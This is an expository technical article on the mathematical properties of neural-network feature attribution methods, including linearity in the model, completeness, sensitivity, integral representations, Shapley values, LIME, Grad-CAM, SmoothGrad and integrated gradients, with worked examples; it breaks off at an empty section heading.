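# Formal properties of gradient-based and attention-based explanation methods for neural networks

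## What an explanation method takes in and gives out

A feature attribution method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number meant to represent that part's importance. In an image classifier the parts are pixels or patches, and people usually view the numbers as a heat map over the image. In a language model the parts are tokens, which are words or word fragments. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that dozens of methods have appeared in the past decade, and that two methods applied to the same prediction often disagree.

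A rule of this kind is a mathematical function, so we can study its mathematical properties. The property that matters most here is linearity in the model. A method is linear in the model if its explanation of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their two explanations. What this requires depends on exactly what the method explains.

### The score, and why its choice matters

A trained classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ (pixel brightnesses, say), and computes layer by layer until it reaches one number for each class. These final numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most classifiers add a last step, the softmax, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

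$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 102 and 100 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The score is the single output that an explanation is about, usually the logit of one class, as in Sarpong and Commey. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead wrote the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability.

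The gradient of the score gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone increases slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit of a softmax network leaves its probabilities on every input, and its training loss, unchanged. But it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. They conclude that an individual logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own.

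*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack VGG19, a standard image classifier. The attack adds the same term to every logit, and this term depends strongly on the units at one corner position of the last pooling layer. On a picture with a soccer ball, the heat maps that Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method for image networks) computes from the logits are badly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities do not change.

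So why not always explain the probability? Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mostly favour doing so. Training adjusts the network through a loss that depends on the probabilities, and on a correctly classified example the gradient of the correct class's probability captures the whole effect of an input on that loss. One logit's gradient does not. But they also see a cost. With two classes, the chain rule gives

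$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i} = y_1 y_2 \left( \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

If the network is 99.9% sure of class 1, the gradient of that class's probability contains a factor of about one thousandth and nearly vanishes. One suggestion is therefore to use logits for Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single input, and probabilities for methods such as integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path of inputs.

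The empirical evidence points the other way. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a planted trigger, so that the pixels that matter are known in advance. The Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities and the path-based methods did better with logits, while neither was consistently better for plain gradient methods. These results do not strictly contradict the theoretical worry about logits, because that worry concerns networks that someone could build, while the benchmark tests networks produced by ordinary training with a trigger added. Still, the choice between logits and probabilities is not settled.

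There is a third option, which is to explain the difference between two logits, $z_1 - z_2$. The added function $g$ cancels out of it, and it does not flatten when the network becomes confident. For a method that is linear in the model this explanation costs nothing extra, since it is the explanation of $z_1$ minus the explanation of $z_2$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a many-class version for Grad-CAM as it stands before its last step. The map for the probability of class $c$ equals

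$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left( E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}} \right)$$

where $p^k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E_k^{\text{pre}}$ is the map for its logit. Whatever raises all the logits equally drops out of the sum. The identity rests on linearity, and it holds because the gradients all belong to one input. On a path of inputs the probabilities change from point to point, and one can no longer pull them out in front.

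### Parts of a network that some methods use

Some methods need only the score, while others, such as Grad-CAM, also use values from inside the network. Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter, or channel, in a layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A high value at one position means roughly that the filter's pattern is present in the corresponding patch of the image. Later layers have coarser grids, so one cell covers a larger patch. For a chosen layer, the head is the part of the network that computes the score from that layer's activations.

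Transformers, the networks behind current language models, carry a vector for each token, and their attention layers mix these vectors. For each token, an attention layer computes a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, called attention weights, with one weight for each token it can draw on. It then adds up those tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The network's trained parameters are also called weights, but they stay fixed after training, whereas the layer computes attention weights afresh for every input. A transformer layer usually runs several attention computations in parallel. Each is called an attention head, which is unrelated to the head in the previous paragraph.

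### A feature attribution as a function

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define a feature attribution as a mapping $\phi$ that takes an input $x$ and a model $f$ and returns $d$ numbers, one per feature. The models must form a vector space, which is a technical way to say that adding two models, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another model. For neural networks this is no great demand. One can run two networks side by side on the same input and add their scores. Linearity in the model is then the requirement that

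$$\phi(x,\, a f + b g) = a\,\phi(x, f) + b\,\phi(x, g)$$

for all models $f$ and $g$ and all numbers $a$ and $b$. The input $x$ stays fixed throughout, so the equation puts no condition on how the explanation changes from one input to the next. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the same thing as an operator: attribution starts from the function $f$ and produces a new function, the attribution to feature $i$, in the way that differentiation starts from a function and produces its derivative.

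Attribution is fairly straightforward when the model is linear, say $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, take the coefficients $w_i$ as the attributions, while Sundararajan and colleagues start from the products $w_i x_i$, which practitioners use to debug linear models. Both choices are linear in the model. Attribution is harder when the slope of $f$ varies with $x$, because a method must then choose which points' slopes to use.

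Many methods measure the change in the score relative to a baseline, which is a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by how people assign blame to a cause, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They use a black image as the baseline for images, while others use an average input or a blurred copy of the input. The choice of baseline can change the attributions even for a tiny model. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the score is 1. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give each feature 1/2. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the score again rises from 0 to 1, but only the second feature has changed, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Both results are correct, but they explain changes from different starting points, so anyone who reports an attribution should also report its baseline.

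The main methods differ in what they need besides the input, and also in what they return.

| Method | What it does | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Takes the slope of the score in each feature, at the input itself | The score as a function | A signed number per feature |
| Integrated gradients | Averages that slope on the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the feature's change | The score and a baseline | A signed number per feature |
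| Shapley values | Averages the change in score from adding a feature, over every order in which the features could arrive | The score and a rule for absent features | A signed number per feature |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the scores of many partly masked copies of the input | The score, a masking rule and a measure of closeness | The coefficients of the simple model |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the feature maps of one layer, each multiplied by its average gradient, and sets negative totals to zero | The score, the feature maps and a choice of layer | A coarse grid of non-negative numbers |
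| Attention maps | Takes the attention weights as importance | The inside of a transformer | A non-negative number per pair of tokens |

Grad-CAM and attention maps do not easily fit the definition of a feature attribution, which takes a function as its argument. Both depend on a network's internals, and two networks with different layers can compute the same function. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), a paper on which methods share a common mathematical form, handles this for Grad-CAM by holding one network and one layer fixed. An attention map is also the same whichever class's score one wants to explain, because the network computes its attention weights on the way to the output.

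### Three things that can be nonlinear

People use "nonlinear" to describe the network, the explanation method and the way a plotting program draws the result, which causes much confusion. The three are independent enough that a small example can show the difference.

**The network in its input.** The earlier function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ gives 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 4 at $(2, 2)$, so doubling the input quadruples the score. Every useful deep network is also nonlinear in its input, because of steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This nonlinearity does not by itself determine the properties of the explanation method.

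The input gradient is linear in the model, even when the model is not linear in its input. For example, the gradient of $f = x_1 x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which equals $(1, 1)$ at the input $(1, 1)$. A second model, $g = -3x_1$, has gradient $(-3, 0)$. The gradient of $f + g$ at $(1, 1)$ is $(-2, 1)$, the sum of the two gradients. Saliency maps, the oldest kind of gradient heat map, take the absolute value of the gradient, as Nielsen and colleagues describe, and this makes them nonlinear in the model. At the same input, the maps for $f$ and $g$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, which add up to $(4, 1)$, but the map for $f + g$ is $(2, 1)$.

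Even for linear networks, the saliency map of a sum of models need not equal the sum of their saliency maps. The models $x_1$ and $-x_1$ both get the saliency map $(1, 0)$, but their sum is zero everywhere and gets $(0, 0)$.

Programs that plot explanations often set negative values to zero (rectification) and then divide by the largest value, so that everything lies between 0 and 1. Rectification turns the gradient $(-2, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, which is also the gradient of the model $x_2$, where the first feature has no effect. Rescaling removes the overall magnitude. At the input $(1, 3)$, the gradient of $f$ is $(3, 1)$ and the gradient of $10f$ is $(30, 10)$, but both are displayed as $(1, 1/3)$. A reader who has only the picture cannot recover the original numbers, so for that reader the method and the display together form one nonlinear rule.

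The boundary between an explanation method and its display is partly a matter of convention, and it affects whether Grad-CAM counts as linear in the model, because the published definition of Grad-CAM ends with rectification. Fanale calls that step a visualization heuristic, but counts standard Grad-CAM as nonlinear and the version without rectification as linear. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, calls Grad-CAM linear, leaving the final rectification aside. It means linear in the text embedding, the vector for a class description, which plays the same role as that class's weights in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Changing the embedding changes the model, so this is a special case of linearity in the model. The two papers agree on the algebra but differ on whether rectification is part of the method.

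### The question

Authors who show that a method is linear in the model often also write it as a weighted sum or an integral. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the model's values at many inputs, and Fanale uses a feature's contributions in many settings. Such a formula is a linear representation of the attribution. Interpretability researchers use a similar phrase, the "linear representation hypothesis", for the unrelated idea that a network stores concepts as directions in its activation space.

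We can then ask which of the six methods are linear in the model, and what we lose with those that are not. Linearity is useful in practice. If a method is linear, then by definition its explanation of the average score of ten networks is the average of its ten explanations, and subtracting its heat map for "wolf" from its heat map for "husky" gives an explanation of why the network preferred one to the other. Linearity does not guarantee a good explanation, since the rule that gives zero to every feature of every model is also linear.

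## Linear attribution methods and their integral form

Researchers often require four properties of a feature attribution: linearity in the model, completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues took this way of judging methods from economics, where it is applied to rules for dividing the cost of a shared project. Under exact definitions, linearity and one further condition imply that an attribution is a weighted sum, or an integral, of the model's outputs at various inputs. Some familiar methods have this form, but integrated gradients does not.

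### Four properties, tested on a product

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is simple enough to check each property by hand. At the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the input gradient is $(1, 1)$ and integrated gradients are $(1/2, 1/2)$.

Linearity lets us compute a model's explanation from the explanations of its parts. The product $x_1 x_2$ equals $\tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac12 x_1^2 - \tfrac12 x_2^2$, so a linear method must combine its explanations of the three squares in the same way. Integrated gradients give $(1, 1)$ for the first term, $(1/2, 0)$ for $\tfrac12 x_1^2$ and $(0, 1/2)$ for $\tfrac12 x_2^2$. Subtracting the last two from the first leaves $(1/2, 1/2)$, which is the integrated gradients explanation of the product.

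Completeness ties the attributions to the score. A method is complete for the baseline $x'$ if, for every model and every input,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi(x, f)_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

For the product, the right-hand side is 1. Integrated gradients satisfy the equation, but the input gradient does not, because its entries add up to 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no method can satisfy sensitivity if its attributions must add up to $f(x)$ itself, with no baseline. Their proof needs only a constant model, say one that outputs 5 for every input. None of its features affects the output, so sensitivity requires every attribution to be zero, but the attributions would have to add up to 5.

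Sensitivity requires that feature $j$ get zero attribution at every input if changing it never changes the score, whatever values the other features have. The product depends on both of its features, so sensitivity doesn't constrain their attributions. This holds even at $(1, 0)$, where changing $x_1$ alone leaves the score at 0, because $x_1$ affects the score whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness contradicts the local requirement that a feature get zero attribution wherever small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a model outputs 0 when $x_1$ is negative and 1 otherwise, and $x_1$ is negative at the baseline. At an input where $x_1$ is well above 0, small changes to any feature have no effect, so every attribution would be zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

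Sundararajan and colleagues call the ignored-feature condition Sensitivity(b). Their Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. In the product, moving from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes only $x_2$ and raises the score from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ must get a non-zero attribution. The input gradient satisfies this condition on the product but violates it on models whose score has levelled off at the input.

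Implementation invariance means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get the same attributions. Any method that is a function of $x$ and $f$ alone has this property automatically. It is a real constraint for methods that work through a network's layers, such as DeepLift, which replaces the slope of each unit by the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two small networks:

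$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function, and both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$. Relative to the baseline $(0, 0)$, the outer unit's input in the left-hand network rises from $-1$ to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so the contributions of 3 and $-1$ that reach the unit become 1.5 and $-0.5$. In the right-hand network the outer unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the contributions stay at 2 and $-1$. DeepLift therefore gives different attributions for the same function, while integrated gradients give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks.

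### Two definitions of linearity

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use "linear" for a different requirement that applies only to models that are sums of one-variable functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. For such a model, the attribution to feature $j$ must equal what the method gives when $f_j$ is the whole model and $x_j$ its only input.

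This definition does not apply to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is not a sum of one-variable functions. Any such sum satisfies $f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$, but for the product the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

A method can satisfy this definition and completeness without being linear in the usual sense. One such rule first gives each feature the change in score when that feature alone moves from its baseline value to its input value. If these changes do not add up to the total change, the rule gives the remainder to the feature with the larger change, or splits it equally in a tie. Sums of one-variable functions leave no remainder, so the rule passes the test of Bilodeau and colleagues. For the product $x_1 x_2$, neither feature changes the score on its own, so the rule splits the remainder of 1 into $(1/2, 1/2)$. The model $x_1$ gets $(1, 0)$. Their sum, $x_1 x_2 + x_1$,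 gets $(2, 0)$, because $x_1$ has the larger change and also takes the remainder. A method linear in the usual sense would give $(3/2, 1/2)$.

The usual definition of linearity implies the other one only with additional assumptions such as completeness and sensitivity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, under these two assumptions, the attribution for a model that depends on $x_j$ alone must be $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$ for feature $j$ and zero for the rest. Usual linearity then adds up these attributions, which gives the result Bilodeau and colleagues require. Without such assumptions, a rule can give every feature the sum of all the partial derivatives. This rule is linear in the model, but it credits $x_1$ with the slope of $f_2$.

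So for complete and sensitive methods, the definition of Bilodeau and colleagues is the weaker one. This makes their limit on what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model apply to more methods.

They also generalise completeness by letting the baseline be a probability distribution over inputs. The attributions must then add up to $f(x)$ minus the average score under that distribution. For example, if the baseline is $(0,0)$ or $(2,2)$ with equal probability, the product $x_1x_2$ has an average score of 2, so its attributions at $(1,1)$ must add up to $-1$. If we instead averaged the two inputs into the single baseline $(1,1)$, the attributions would have to add up to 0.

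### From linearity to an integral

Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive, and of the usual axioms they keep only linearity, in the usual sense. They add a continuity condition. Suppose that a sequence of models $f_n$ approaches $f$ uniformly, which means that the largest difference between their outputs, over all inputs, shrinks to zero. Then the attributions for $f_n$ must approach the attributions for $f$. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the models are continuous functions, a classical theorem named after Riesz and Markov gives

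$$\phi(x, f)_j = \int_{[0,1]^d} f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

Here $\mu_{j,x}$ is a signed measure with a finite total, which assigns a positive or negative weight to each region of the input space. To get the importance of feature $j$, we multiply the model's output at each point $y$ by the weight there and add up the results. The measure can depend on the feature and the input $x$, but not on the model, and it is unique for a given method.

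Taimeskhanov and Garreau illustrate the idea with two features. They divide the square of possible inputs into small cells and replace $f$ with a staircase model that is constant on each cell. The staircase is a weighted sum of indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on one cell and 0 elsewhere. By linearity, the explanations of the indicators determine the explanation of the staircase. As the cells shrink, the staircase approaches $f$ uniformly, so by continuity its explanation approaches that of $f$.

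One way to explain a cell's indicator is to give feature 1 the cell's height if $x_1$ lies in the cell's horizontal range, and zero otherwise. The sum over cells then converges to $\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy$, the average score when feature 1 keeps its value and feature 2 varies. Feature 2 is treated symmetrically. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, this rule gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, the same as integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$. At $(1, 0)$, it still gives feature 1 a half, while integrated gradients gives it zero.

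All the premises do some work:

- Linearity is necessary because integrals are linear. Saliency maps, which take absolute values, cannot be integrals of this kind.
- Continuity is necessary too. If the total amount of charge, ignoring signs, is $C$, then changing the model's output by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere changes the integral by at most $C\varepsilon$. A method that can jump when the model barely changes has no such $C$.
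- Bounded inputs keep the charge from escaping. With one feature that ranges over the whole real line, consider the rule "report the value that the score approaches as the feature grows without limit". For models that have such a limit it is linear and continuous, but no arrangement of charge on actual inputs reproduces it.
- The models must be continuous functions, which ReLU networks are. But the method must also have an answer for every continuous model, and the input gradient has none at a kink.

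The attributions of a complete method add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the features' charges must sum to $+1$ at the input, $-1$ at the baseline, and zero everywhere else. A sensitive method gives zero for every constant model, so the total charge for each feature must be zero. The averaging rule has total charge 1 for each feature, so it gives both features an attribution of 1 in a model that always outputs 1.

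### Which methods have the integral form

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In attribution the features are the players. For a set $S$ of features, let $x_S$ be the input with the features in $S$ at their actual values and all the others at their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \big]$$

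The bracket is the change in score when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. For the product, whichever feature is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets a half.

The Shapley value is a finite sum of model outputs with fixed coefficients, so the theorem applies to it. For $x_1$ in a two-feature model with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the charge is $+1/2$ at each of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and $-1/2$ at each of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For any number of features, the positive charges total at most 1, and so do the negative ones in absolute value. Therefore, if the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.01, their Shapley values for the same input and baseline differ by at most 0.02.

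Absent features can be set to a fixed baseline, or the score can be averaged over a data distribution. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares the fixed baseline with two such averages. The marginal version draws the absent features independently of the present ones, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the present ones. Both are linear in the model if the data distribution is fixed, and for a bounded model both are integrals of its output.

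The conditional version can fail sensitivity. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, and the inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. At the input $(1, 1)$, knowing only $x_1$ raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8, while knowing $x_2$ raises it to 1. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.4 and 0.6, so $x_1$ gets 0.4 even though the model ignores it. The marginal values are 0 and 1. Shapley values do satisfy a dummy axiom, but it applies to the game, and $x_1$ is not a dummy in the conditional game because it helps to predict $x_2$.

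Even with the same fixed baseline, more than one method can satisfy all four properties. Shapley values and integrated gradients both do, but they give different attributions for $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature and determines $f$ all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

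LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly masked copies of the input, gives more weight in the fit to copies closer to the original. With a squared-error fit and a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients, the attributions are

$$w = (Z^\top W Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top W\, \mathbf{f}$$

where each row of $Z$ records which features one copy retains, $W$ holds the closeness weights, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists the model's scores. Everything to the left of $\mathbf{f}$ depends only on the masks and the settings. As Fanale points out, the coefficients are therefore a fixed linear function of the scores, provided that the choice of masks does not depend on the model. The charge then sits at the masked copies. Two runs with freshly drawn masks are two slightly different linear methods, so anyone who wants to add or subtract LIME explanations should reuse the same masks.

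Suppose LIME explains the product using all four masks and no penalty. The unmasked copy has weight 1, each copy with one masked feature has weight 1/2, and the fully masked copy has weight 1/4. The best fit has a constant term of $-4/9$ and coefficients $(2/3, 2/3)$. The coefficients add up to 4/3, but the score changed by 1, so LIME is not complete, although it is linear in the model.

LIME often keeps only the few most important features to shorten the explanation, and this breaks linearity. Suppose that it keeps one feature and weights the four masks equally. The model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ gets $(3, 0)$ and the model $2x_2$ gets $(0, 2)$. Their sum, $3x_1 + 4x_2$, gets $(0, 4)$, where a linear method would give $(3, 2)$. Fanale accurately describes this version of LIME as a family of linear methods, one for each set of retained features, but the procedure as a whole is not linear because the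 retained set depends on the model.

The input gradient is linear and fails the continuity condition. Consider the models

$$f_n(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\sin\big(n^2 (x_1 - x_2)\big)}{n}$$

The output of $f_n$ never exceeds $1/n$ in absolute value, so these models approach the zero model uniformly. But the gradient is $(n, -n)$ at $(1,1)$ and at every other point where $x_1 = x_2$. For $n = 100$, the score stays within 0.01 of zero while the attributions are 100 and $-100$, which no arrangement of charge can reproduce.

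For a narrow class of models, a slope can still be written as an integral. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that for a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, twice the average score along the edge of the unit square where $x_2 = 0$ equals $w_1$. The same calculation gives 0 for the product $x_1 x_2$, whose slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$.

Integrated gradients average slopes along a path and satisfy completeness. With one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which is $f(x) - f(x')$, a charge of $+1$ at the input and $-1$ at the baseline. With two or more features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and integrated gradients can be far larger than the Shapley values, as the same models $f_n$ show. Every point on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ has $x_1 = x_2$, so the slopes are $n$ and $-n$ all along it and the integrated gradients are $(n, -n)$. These sum to $0$, as completeness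 requires, but the Shapley values of $f_n$ are at most $1/n$ in size.

Ordinary training may never produce a network as jagged as $f_n$. Still, integrated gradients integrate the model's partial derivatives, and for two or more features no formula that integrates the model's outputs instead gives the same result for every model. The methods that Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover from their theorem are all averages of outputs, and do not include integrated gradients. Both gradient methods become continuous if two models count as close only when their partial derivatives as well as their outputs are close. The corresponding theorem has an integral of the outputs plus integrals of the partial derivatives.

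SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, to make noisy heat maps cleaner. Unlike the plain gradient, this average does have the integral form. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, Stein's identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x + \varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_j\, f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

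The formula follows from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from $f$ to the Gaussian density of the noise, so the right-hand side contains no derivatives of $f$. It holds for any ReLU network. The charge is positive where feature $j$ is above its value in the input and negative where it is below, and it fades with distance from the input. Gaussian noise can push inputs outside the range from 0 to 1, so the Riesz–Markov theorem does not strictly apply, but the formula is already an integral.

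It also implies that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\delta$, their SmoothGrad attributions differ by at most about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$. This bound weakens as the noise shrinks, and without noise there is no bound. In practice, programs average the gradients at a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Because this average is a finite sum of plain gradients, it can violate the bound if a model has steep ripples at exactly those copies. Averaging $\varepsilon_j f(x+\varepsilon)/\sigma^2$ over the same copies would avoid the problem, although the estimate is often noisier.

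### GRALIS: integrals of contributions

Fanale takes a different route in the GRALIS paper and arrives at a form that includes integrated gradients. One first chooses an index set $\mathcal{Q}$, whose elements are the settings in which one measures a feature's effect, such as sets of other features or points on a path. The marginal contribution $\Delta_i(q)$ is the effect of feature $i$ in setting $q$. These contributions belong to a Hilbert space, which here is a space of functions on $\mathcal{Q}$ where two functions are close if their average squared difference is small. Fanale's theorem states that if the attribution depends linearly and continuously on $\Delta_i$, then

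$$\phi_i = \int_{\mathcal{Q}} w(q)\, \Delta_i(q)\, d\mu(q)$$

for exactly one weight function $w$ in that space, where $\mu$ is a measure on $\mathcal{Q}$ chosen in advance. The proof is a direct application of another theorem by Riesz, according to which every continuous linear function on a Hilbert space has this form. Fanale calls $(\mathcal{Q}, w, \Delta)$ the canonical triple, and writes four methods in this way.

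| Method | Index set | Weight | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | All sets of other features | Probability that exactly this set arrives before the feature | Change in score when the feature joins the set |
| LIME, with fixed masks and no feature selection | The masked copies | The copy's coefficient in the regression formula | The model's score on the copy |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from baseline to input | The feature's change from baseline to input | Slope of the score in that feature |
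| Unrectified Grad-CAM, for one cell of the map | All channels and positions in the chosen layer | One divided by the number of positions | Slope of the score in that activation, times the same channel's activation at the cell |

The models $f_n$ are not a problem in this setting, because the contributions for integrated gradients are the slopes, which equal $n$ along the whole path. The contributions are therefore far from zero in Fanale's sense, even though the models' outputs are close to zero.

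The full definition of a triple also requires that the weights be positive and add up to 1, and that in each setting the contributions of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The theorem holds without either condition, and not all four methods meet them. Fanale notes that the weight for integrated gradients is negative whenever a feature is below its baseline value, and that LIME is not complete.

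The theorem adds little on its own, because it applies only after someone has chosen the marginal contributions, and that choice largely determines the attribution. Suppose the index set has a single element, the contribution is the absolute value of the slope, $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$, and the weight is 1. The attribution then equals the contribution, so it is linear and continuous in the contribution, and the theorem's stated conditions hold. But this attribution is the saliency map, which is not linear in the model. The same construction works for standard Grad-CAM if the rectified value serves as the contribution.

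Fanale is right to exclude standard Grad-CAM because of its rectification, but the exclusion also requires the contributions to be linear in the model. Fanale mentions this requirement for changes in score but does not list it among the theorem's conditions. With the requirement added, every linear method qualifies, because one can take a single setting and use the attribution itself as the contribution. The Riesz–Markov theorem, by contrast, derives the weights from how the method behaves on models, so it can rule out a method such as integrated gradients.

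Fanale acknowledges that the weights are unique only for a given choice of index set, measure and contributions, and that different features may need different index sets. Fanale also cites earlier uses of Riesz's theorem in attribution and several earlier frameworks that cover overlapping groups of methods. The broadest of these, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) by Gevaert and Saeys, rewrites methods that remove features using a single way of splitting a model into additive parts. Fanale acknowledges that this framework is more general than GRALIS. The triple offers a common notation for what each method measures and how it weights the measurements.

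The paper correctly excludes attention maps from the linear methods, since they do not depend on the score, whereas any linear explanation doubles when the score doubles. Its abstract also lists "saliency methods with smoothing" as nonlinear, which is too broad. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it is linear in the model. Smoothing becomes nonlinear only when the method also takes absolute values or squares. For example, for the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with noise of variance 0.25, the average squared slope in $x_1$ is 1.25. For the doubled model $2x_1 x_2$ it is 5, where a linear method would give 2.5.

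Fanale also proposes an attribution method called GRALIS. It uses Shapley weights, but replaces each change in score with an integrated gradient along a path on which feature $i$ and the features already present move together from the baseline. A further weight favours sets that have moved only a little from the baseline. The method is linear in the model, since none of its weights depend on the model, but it is not complete. Without the further weight, it assigns attributions of $(1/4, 1/4)$ for the product, so half of the change in score is missing. The paper derives the general rule that when the score contains a product of $d$ different features, measured from the baseline, the method distributes only $1/d$ of that term's value. The further weight can cause additional errors, and on images of breast tissue the sum of the attributions differed from the change in score by about 0.40 on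 average.

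## Input gradients and integrated gradients

The input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all start from the slope of the score $f$ in each feature. They differ in where they take that slope and in what they multiply it by:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad\quad (\text{gradient} \times \text{input})_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

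$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point where we take the gradient moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain multiplying the gradient by the input with a model of an investor's future capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The investor has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

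For a linear model, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution to the score relative to a baseline of 0. It can fail when the slope changes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At the input $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though the score has risen by 1 from the baseline $x = 0$. This problem is known as saturation. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2, and integrated gradients gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

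Programs approximate the integral by averaging the slope at $m$ evenly spaced points. In this example, the usual formula gives 0.8 with 10 points, 0.98 with 100 points, and 0 with two points, because both fall where the computed slope is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score.

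### Why integrated gradients are complete

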